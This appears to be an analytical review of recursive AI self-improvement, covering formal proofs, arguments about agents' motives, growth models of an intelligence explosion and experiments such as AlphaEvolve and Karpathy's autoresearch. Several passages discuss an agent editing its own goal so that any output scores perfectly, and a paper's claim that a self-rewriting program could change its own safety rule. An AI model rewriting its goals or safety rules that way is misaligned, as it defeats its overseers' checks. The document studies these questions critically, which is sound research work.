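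Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI has a similar threshold, which they call "introspection": the ability to simulate one's own operation well enough to find and correct faults. A system below the threshold can improve only partially or with outside help, while one above it can keep improving itself. The word "introspection" comes from human psychology, but the formal definition requires only that a program can run a copy of itself for a limited number of steps.

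Kleene's recursion theorem can be used to construct a program that recovers its own text, evaluates itself and writes a successor. For any computable method of transforming program texts, the theorem guarantees a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. In this construction, the method is to simulate the program for a limited time, score the run and modify the text based on the score. Self-examination of this kind therefore involves no logical contradiction, but whether the modifications are improvements depends on how the program scores and modifies itself.

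Their completeness theorem is meant to show that such a program can reach every possible program text by repeatedly modifying itself. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries all possible strings until it produces the required text. But under the paper's definitions, a program's current evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier returns the text unchanged will never change. The proof therefore shows only what a suitable modifier could reach, and doesn't establish the theorem for every such program. The same gap affects their conclusion that no safety rule written inside the program is secure. The design doesn't protect any part of the text from change, but it doesn't follow that every such program can change its own safety rule.

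The necessity theorem has stronger assumptions than sustained improvement requires. It applies to a finite system that gets none of its code from outside and can write any content into any part of itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a system must contain a description of itself and machinery to read it. That conclusion is close to their assumption, because a system that can rewrite every part of itself needs access to every part. They don't prove that an improving system must be able to rewrite every part of itself. A company already stores its model's weights and training code on its own computers, and its staff can give the code to a model that has no description of itself. Zhang and colleagues would call that process externally supported, but it could still produce better models.

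They also prove, using Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it meets a given standard of performance. Developers can still measure how a particular program does on a particular set of tasks within a time limit, which is why the paper's construction uses one. In another theorem, they show that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, but only after they replace its evaluator and modifier with Schmidhuber's proof checker and proof searcher.

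The paper reviews earlier work, without new experiments, and concludes that current language models have only partial self-knowledge. It suggests several causes, including the models' lack of access to their own numbers and the limited computation in a single pass through the network. It presents this as an assessment of the models' architecture and acknowledges that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. Language models may face a threshold of this kind, but the proofs do not establish one.

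### Why an agent might improve itself

Schmidhuber builds the search for rewrites into his machine. Omohundro argues that a designer would not have to, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to improve itself. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so an agent whose goal is to play chess or prove theorems will achieve more if it makes a change that makes it better at that. An agent that can recognise this will look for such changes, and will try to understand its own workings in order to find them.

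The argument works only if the agent gains more from improving itself than it loses by doing so. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward an hour and can stop work for ten hours to become 20 per cent faster. With 100 hours left, it earns 90 × 1.2 = 108 units if it stops and 100 if it doesn't. With 40 hours left, it earns 36 if it stops and 40 if it doesn't. It breaks even at 60 hours. An agent with a short task, or one whose attempts to improve itself usually fail, may have no reason to try.

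An agent could also raise its score by changing its goal. If its goal is to write fast training code, it could edit the goal so that any code counts as perfect. Omohundro expects agents to avoid this in most cases, because an agent that no longer cared about speed would stop writing fast code. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when he is right by comparing three idealised agents:

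- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have at the time. It makes the edit, because the new goal gives full marks for everything.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goal, but doesn't anticipate that the edit will change its behaviour. It sees no harm in the edit and may make it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present goal and anticipates the change in behaviour. It makes only edits that do no harm by its present standard.

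Each name stands for a formula for valuing future actions, though it sounds like a human character. The Gödel machine also judges a proposed change of goal by its present goal, and Schmidhuber argues that it therefore cannot adopt a bogus goal that promises easy rewards. The result for the realistic agent assumes that the agent acts optimally from the start and that the environment doesn't respond to the edit itself, as it would if someone paid the agent to change its goal. Such an agent cannot get better at choosing its actions, so the result covers whether its goals last but not growth in ability.

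In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes how much follows from instrumental convergence, the thesis that different goals lead to the same means. He asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that it would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance, and favour choices that open up more choices later, but he finds no general tendency towards self-improvement.

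A small example shows how a preference for keeping options open arises. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of them. One action leads to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later between the other two. The second action can lead to the agent's favourite outcome two times out of three, so the agent will usually take it. An agent might likewise tend to improve itself if doing so gave it more options, but someone would have to show that it did. The calculation also depends on what counts as a separate outcome, as optimisation power does.

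Gallow's result weakens the claim that almost any goal would give a system reason to improve itself, but it doesn't settle which goals actual systems will have, because companies don't pick goals at random. A company might train an agent on long projects where better tools help, and that agent could then have the reason to improve itself that Omohundro describes. Someone would have to study the agent's training and behaviour to establish whether it does.

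### Improvement without an agent that wants it

Self-improvement may not need such an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler treats it as the automation of AI research and development. Developers can automate the tasks one at a time, using systems that finish a limited job and then stop. They add the results to a shared set of tools for the next round.

In the training code example, one model could suggest changes and another could write tests. A scheduling program could run the tests, and staff could decide which changes to adopt. The company supplies the purpose, so no model needs a goal that lasts beyond its task.

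Drexler shows that recursive improvement can happen without agency. He cannot show that companies will keep the two separate, since they may find that agents with broader goals are cheaper or faster. He also leaves open how much of the research will remain hard to divide into tasks. A company may automate coding and testing and still depend on people to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

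In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a related difficulty by asking what the "self" is. He accepts that models have improved at coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers train models by reinforcing the text that leads to correct ones. But he argues that this success does not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

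He also compares a closed improvement loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker until the echoes turn into noise. Many AI agents are copies of a single trained model, so they may converge on the same ideas. He thinks the loop needs varied input and something that can change the signals guiding it. How well the loop works therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary and on what supplies those signals.

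The comparison fits a group of models that judge one another's work without any outside check. It fits the training-code example less well, because the company's tests can contradict what every copy expected. The copies may still propose similar changes, but the company can add new data, change the model or bring in people with other ideas. Salvaggio himself says that providing diversity is not impossible. His objection is therefore stronger against forecasts in which a single model improves itself in isolation than against those in which the development process keeps taking in new evidence.

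He also frames the problem as finding signals that can replace human judgement. Human judgement is the usual standard because people currently choose most research directions, but a replacement needn't resemble it as long as it reliably identifies changes that lead to better models. Nobody may know how to construct such a signal for long or unusual projects, and that would remain a problem however the models worked inside.

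### Is the rational agent an idealised person?

Omohundro, Everitt and Gallow all reason about agents that choose the best means to their ends. Economists and mathematicians developed much of the theory of such agents to describe how people choose or should choose. A critic could therefore object that the rational agent is an idealized person, and that these arguments still assume human motives without saying so.

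The theory is partly based on the way we describe people, since it separates beliefs from goals and assigns both to a single decision-maker that lasts through time. But it leaves out pride, boredom, fear and most other human motives. It also makes assumptions about the agent that hold for neither people nor programs that edit their own code. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models separate the agent from its environment, allow it to model that environment in every detail, and never require it to reason about its own parts.

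The argument therefore depends on agency, which is a narrower assumption than resemblance to people. A chess program can meet it within chess by consistently choosing moves that raise its chance of winning, but a language model that doesn't keep the same aim from morning to afternoon may not. Researchers can investigate whether an AI system has stable goals and acts on them by studying its behaviour, without deciding whether it feels or wants anything as people do.

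The ideal agent is also least accurate as a model in the case that matters most for self-improvement, when an agent must judge a smarter successor. A standard expected-utility maximiser weighs the consequences of each option, so it would need to predict what the successor would do. According to MIRI's summary, Fallenstein and Soares reject expected utility maximisation as a model here because it does not reflect the Vingean principle. A real system would have to rely on incomplete evidence about its successor, and Omohundro's argument doesn't establish how much evidence is enough.

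Neither the proofs nor the arguments about motives establish how fast a system would improve itself. Two Gödel machines can satisfy the same optimality theorem even if one finds its first useful rewrite in a second and the other takes 40 million years. Drexler's research process could likewise double its output every month, or gain a little each year and then level off. To predict the speed, a forecaster needs to know how much each improvement helps in finding the next, and how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

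## Growth models of the improvement loop

A growth model describes the pace of improvement with an equation. Let A be a number for how capable or efficient an AI system is, such as how many copies of a model a company can run on its computers. A common choice of equation is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k sets the pace, and r is the growth exponent. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and if r is below 1 it less than doubles it.

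Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After t years, A is (1 + t/5)^5 if r is 0.8, e^t if r is 1, and 1 ÷ (1 − t/5)^5 if r is 1.2.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

When r is 1.2, the divisor reaches zero at five years, so A grows past every finite level before then, which is called singular growth. But after one year the three cases are so close together that an observer whose measurements might be wrong by a fifth could not tell them apart.

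A forecaster can find the five-year date by adding up the time that each small rise in A takes, which is the size of the rise divided by the speed at that point. With r at 1.2, the sum from A = 1 upwards is

∫ dA ÷ A^1.2 = 5 years.

When r is 1, the sum has no limit, so exponential growth never reaches such a date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the requirement that the sum be finite the blow-up condition, and uses it to show that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. One example is dA/dt = A × log A. If A starts at 2.7, it reaches about 10⁶⁴ after five years, yet there is no date by which it passes every level. Growth could take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another. A modeller who starts from A^r excludes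 this case, since every r above 1 gives singular growth.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. Exponential growth describes the early rise of many populations that later level off, and an equation with r above 1 could likewise fit part of an intelligence explosion before it approaches some limit.

### Turns of the loop take time

In the equation, each gain feeds back at once, but a company has to train and test a model before the model can help with the next one. Suppose a turn of the loop takes a year and adds A^1.2 to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after the first year, then 4.3, 10, 26, and about 76 after the fifth. In the continuous version, A passes every finite level by the end of the fifth year. Yearly growth is still faster than exponential, because A doubles in the first year and nearly triples in the fifth. After ten years A is about 300,000. But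 A stays finite after any number of years, however large r is, because each year adds only a finite amount.

Ord therefore lets the generation time, the time that one turn takes, change from turn to turn. He proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

Without the first condition, the loop completes only finitely many turns by any given date. Without the second, A never rises above some fixed level, even after infinitely many turns. If the turns take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding 1 to A on each turn is enough for a singularity. If they take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each turn multiplies A by 2^A.

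This theorem is arithmetic and applies to any loop that works in separate turns. Ord's forecast also depends on the claim that generation times cannot shrink to zero, which he supports with evidence from engineering. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Within seconds, an agent can redesign its scaffold, the ordinary code that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. But Ord expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too.

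If generation times reach a minimum and each generation still raises A by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential at machine speed. Ord describes a possible sequence in which growth is exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens generation times, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally levels off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

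Ord's result also means that a doubling time shrinking towards zero doesn't establish singular growth, because A may be gaining more on each turn. Suppose a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. An observer who assumed dA/dt = k × A^r would infer a singularity, but if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

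### Solomonoff's machines

An early model of this kind appears in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's retelling, the generation time shrinks because AI systems speed up the computers they run on. The doublings of speed take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, the same series as in Yudkowsky's 1996 article.

Solomonoff's own version is continuous and has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

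d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines. Solomonoff sets the constant a at 0.173, which would make computing power per dollar double every four years if c stayed at 1. As machines join the community, that doubling takes less time, so the same budget buys more machines.

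In Solomonoff's model, cutting spending a hundredfold makes the singularity take only about five times as long to arrive. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21½. Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought at least a hundredfold growth was likely within the 11 years.

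As in Yudkowsky's article, the dates depend on the pace of human engineers. Solomonoff also measured machines by how many human scientists they were equivalent to, but he questioned this conversion in an afterthought. He expected a machine with n times a person's processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas that people can exchange only through speech.

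### Which claims survive a change of scale

Researchers can rank systems the same way and still disagree about what numbers to assign them. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The same progress is therefore roughly linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and Ord sees no general agreement about which scale is more natural.

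The growth exponent also changes with the scale. If r is 1.2 for A, it is 1.4 for the square root of A, but both quantities become infinite at five years, as does the logarithm of A. So if two measures each grow without limit whenever the other does, either both become infinite at a finite date or neither does. Whether growth is faster than exponential, however, can depend on the measure. A quantity that grows as e^(e^t) grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm, e^t, grows only exponentially.

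Even a singularity in one measure can disappear in a second measure that has an upper limit. Suppose a system makes fatal mistakes at random, on average one in every eight hours of work. It will finish an eight-hour task about 37 per cent of the time. With one mistake in 80 hours it will succeed 90 per cent of the time, and with one in 800 hours, 99 per cent. If the time between mistakes rose to infinity by some date, the success rate would only rise to 100 per cent. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for a singularity that depends on the choice of measure.

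Ord applies the argument to the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean that the model could reliably do tasks like those in METR's test at any length. The model might still be poor at original work or at learning from a few examples, and another system might solve harder problems with less computation. Ord also doubts that a longer time horizon would by itself shorten generation times, because it measures how long a system can work without failing, not how fast it works.

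Efficiency is a flawed measure of intelligence for a similar reason. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would let current designs succeed at tasks whose results can't be evaluated by a program.

### From human researchers to AI labour

To explain where r might come from, economists use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

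dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where:

- A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers
- δ is how productive each researcher is
- λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is ½, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast
- β is above 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, A has the exponent 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, progress stays exponential because population growth keeps increasing the number of researchers.

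Now suppose that AI systems can do the research. Let A be their efficiency and C the computing power available to run them, so that the amount of labour is C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and

r = 1 + λ − β.

In this continuous model, growth therefore becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra research labour from more efficient AI systems outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

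Tom Davidson, who has written several of these models, and his co-authors state the threshold in terms of the ratio λ/β, which they call r. This ratio passes 1 when the growth exponent does, but the two usually have different values. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If both parameters are ten times smaller, the ratio is still 1.2 but the exponent is 1.01. With k at 1 per year and A starting at 1, this change delays the singularity from year 10 to year 100.

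*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, similarly distinguishes fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress but does not affect whether it amplifies itself, much as changing k does not change r. The transition to self-amplifying progress need not come at a particular level of capability, so the model does not require a "human-level" machine. Companies that share improvements may also be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them would be alone.

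Ord points out that the derivation describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. Each AI researcher is as good as before, but the company can afford to run more of them. He treats this as something like a lower bound, since the company could also work on improving each researcher.

### Estimates from the record of human research

Historical growth rates provide an estimate of the ratio. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth of A is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β. If that growth is steady, L^λ and A^β must be rising at the same rate, which gives

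λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L.

For example, if efficiency grew at 30 per cent a year and research effort at 20 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5. The calculation doesn't produce λ and β separately, so it shows which side of the threshold a field is on but not the growth exponent.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb applied this kind of reasoning to industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that steady progress took ever more research effort, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This is evidence that β is well above zero, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, because the products of those industries did not do the research.

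Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a more favourable result for AI itself in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. In their model, this makes the loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They think the first systems to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, on the same computers.

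Estimates for particular kinds of software are less conclusive. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had the best data for the chess program Stockfish, and estimated its returns to research at 0.825. If these returns are the ratio λ/β, a doubling of research effort would eventually raise performance by a factor of 2^0.825, or about 1.8. An AI system that gained only 1.8 times as much labour from each doubling of effort could not pay for the next doubling. For other software they give these 90 per cent intervals:

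| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of experience needed | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical formulas can be true | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues also warn that the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates the returns for computer chess by a large margin. Forecasts that use this shortcut may therefore overstate the likelihood of an explosion.

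Another problem is that automation could increase research labour far more suddenly than hiring ever has. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how the conventional model infers an explosion from historical growth rates. Its title refers to the objection that research can only be divided among so many workers at once. In Jones's equation, this means that a value of λ that fits a laboratory that doubles its staff in a year may be too high for one that gains a million AI workers in a week.

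The doubt would remain even if the historical estimates were perfect, since they describe human teams. Copies of one model might duplicate more work than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas, or less, if they can read everything the others have tried. It is easier to argue that β carries over from people to machines, because it partly reflects how many good ideas a field contains. But people first find the ideas that come easily to them, and another kind of researcher might find the rest in a different order.

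### Can labour replace computing power?

Jones's equation has one input, researchers, but AI research also needs computers for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing one computer might get little more done than a hundred would. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough labour can make up for scarce computing if σ is above 1, but computing eventually limits the work if σ is below 1.

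When σ is ½ and computing and labour have equal weight, research effort is 1 ÷ (½ ÷ computing + ½ ÷ labour). If both inputs start at 1, effort is also 1. Raising labour alone to 9 increases effort to 1.8, and unlimited labour would increase it only to 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for the growth equation. If σ is above 1, the threshold is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the work must exceed β. If σ is below 1, more labour cannot cause an explosion. One would occur only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find, and then human researchers alone could have started it. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible.

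They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so a company that could easily replace staff with computing had reason to do so. They assumed that AI systems had contributed no research labour before 2025.

Their first model counts all research computing alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing replace each other easily. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra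 experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second model, because it fixes the number of large experiments by assumption. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

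AI systems doing research might also use experiments differently from people. The company in the earlier example tests its training code on small models because those tests cost less. If AI systems became better than people at predicting large models' results from tests on small ones, they could run more useful experiments on the same computers. Whitfill and Wu's second model holds that ability constant. If it improved, human companies' past spending would be a poor guide to how much computing automated research needs, though it would still need some.

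### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions into a condition that companies could measure. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up progress in AI capabilities even if outside inputs, such as staff and training computers, do not grow. They avoid calling this "recursive self-improvement" because some writers apply that term to any technology that contributes to its own progress and others only to full automation. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Full automation guarantees neither self-sustaining acceleration nor an intelligence explosion, since diminishing returns or a shortage of some input could still slow progress.

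In their core feedback loop, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help to improve the algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. The loop sustains an acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

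They estimate the terms as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so, roughly, has research effort, counting staff and computing. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return to research of 1.
2. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.
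3. The effect of capability on research effort is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is about 15 per cent more research effort for each index point.

This is because tripling efficiency adds 7 points. Each point increases research effort by 15 per cent, so 7 points, compounded, increase it nearly threefold, which is about enough to produce the next tripling.

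For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues took the 16-point difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that a recent model made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seemed to be strengthening and might become strong enough soon.

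The conclusion depends heavily on the first estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would add only about 4 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones.

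Passing the test would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose the company's ten-day training run has two five-day stages, and AI can speed up only the first. Even if that stage took no time, the run would still take five days. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate first, because programs can check results in coding or mathematics more easily than in most other work.

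Other loops run through the economy, since better AI brings in revenue that can be spent on more computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add these to the loops inside research. When they simulate full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other sectors, they get a singularity within six years. This is compatible with the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, because the simulation starts from a level of automation that companies had not reached. Ord's theorem also applies to the simulation. If each cycle of these loops takes some minimum time, the real process could follow the simulation for a while but would not reach its singularity.

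### Many copies or better researchers

Jones's equation adds up labour as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks, defining capability as the share of the tasks that AI can do and efficiency as how much work it does on them per unit of computing.

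Capability and efficiency both have to improve. In his model, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about six times what people achieve alone, because people still have to do the other half. At 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times, but a company that can afford few AI workers can't reach it. An explosion requires the returns to research to exceed 1 for capability and for efficiency separately.

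Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent figure therefore largely reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving. The model also leaves out companies' need for computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion for the reasons that Whitfill and Wu examine.

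His objection to adding up labour relies on an analogy with human students and a human expert. The objection may also hold for machines, but researchers can test it without the analogy by giving a hard problem to one strong model and to many copies of a weaker one. His estimate of capability also depends on human performance, because it uses METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people.

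### What remains without the human record

Several of these results are pure mathematics. An exponent above 1 gives a singularity in the continuous equation, a loop with a minimum generation time has no singularity, and replacing L with C × A gives r = 1 + λ − β. These results hold for any system that fits the equations, but they don't show that an AI company fits them.

All the forecasts with dates or probabilities use human data. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from data on companies whose researchers were people, and Eth and Davidson count human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues say they combine people, AI systems and experiments into a single measure of effort so that they can "use historical data on human inputs to calibrate what will happen with AI inputs".

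Some of these data describe the present without assuming that AI resembles human cognition. People still did much of the work at AI companies in 2026, so a measurement of how much a new model speeds up the whole process rightly includes them. Forecasters assume a resemblance when they apply the result to a process in which AI systems have replaced the staff, and suppose that these systems duplicate work, run out of ideas and need experiments at the same rates as people.

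Direct measurements could replace part of the human record. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may be able to measure how capability affects algorithmic progress without fully understanding AI capabilities or how they differ from human ones. A company could give successive models the same computers and the same research problem, then record how much each improves the training code and how long each turn of the loop takes. But Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without an assumption about the form of the equation beyond that range. The measurements are better evidence about the next few turns of the loop than about much later ones.

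They would also have to be precise, because small differences matter near the threshold. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, as it might be for human teams, r is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If copies of a model duplicate more of one another's work, so that λ is 0.4, r is 0.9 and growth slows. A company could narrow the uncertainty by setting ten copies to work on a problem, then a hundred, and measuring how much faster the larger group makes progress.

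## Experiments with programs that improve programs

Researchers have run small improvement loops since about 1980. In recent ones, a language model usually proposes changes to a program, a test scores each new version, and ordinary code keeps the versions that score well. Unlike records of human research, these experiments give direct evidence about machines. How much they reveal about recursive self-improvement depends on what each loop could change.

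Many of these experiments use a coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read and edit files and run programs. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) represents such an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the numbers inside the model, which change only through training, and Σ is the scaffold, which an agent can edit in minutes. Most recent experiments do not change θ.

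### Three early systems

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for good designs. It stored the heuristics in the same form as the designs, so one heuristic could alter another. Lenat used it to design fleets for the space war game Traveller and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. He was part of the evaluator, because he reviewed the program's output and threw out poor ideas, and he claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. EURISKO's heuristics did not keep improving one another. Lenat concluded that the program lacked everyday knowledge, and he spent much of his later career building a database of it.

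DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations chose better ones, and the network then trained on those choices and on the results of the games, so better play produced better training data. AlphaZero started with random moves, knowing the rules but having no human games to learn from, and soon beat the strongest existing programs. But the loop could improve only its play, because it changed only the numbers in the network and used a training method fixed by the designers.

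In the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for new versions of another program and keeps the one that scores best. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better over several rounds, but with weaker models it got worse. Both cases started from the same code, so running the improver on itself is not enough to make it better if the language model is too weak to find useful changes.

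### Speeding up the training of models

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns a score. Gemini, the company's family of language models, proposes edits. A database keeps the best programs along with some that work differently, and AlphaEvolve includes a selection of them in later prompts to the model. In one test, DeepMind gave the model the original program every time instead of earlier successes. The results were worse, so the system gained something from building on its own discoveries.

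AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code that trains Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. That code therefore probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved little more than 5 per cent. Gemini also proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so the saving could help to produce a model that proposes better ones. However, DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said they would take months to feed into the next version.

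Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run a smaller loop of this kind. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a set of programs in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Karpathy explains in *autoresearch* (2026) that only three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model's design and training routine, all of which the agent may change. The third contains written instructions for the agent, which a person revises.

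The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text that was not in the training data. It keeps the edit if the predictions improve and discards it otherwise. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The time limit makes very different designs comparable, since a larger model's slower training counts against it. It also means the agent selects designs for how well they work after five minutes on a particular machine, and these may not be the best for a month of training on thousands of machines.

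*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11 per cent. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a public record of how quickly people can train a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, the agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes carried over to a 24-layer model and lowered the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

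The leaderboard also puts that gain in proportion. Karpathy had set the previous record by switching to training texts that another contributor recommended, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27 per cent. In the public version of autoresearch, agents may not edit the data file, so no agent, however capable, could have made that change. Nobody has shown that an agent would have found the better texts if allowed to look. But a loop can run out of improvements in the part it controls while larger ones remain elsewhere.

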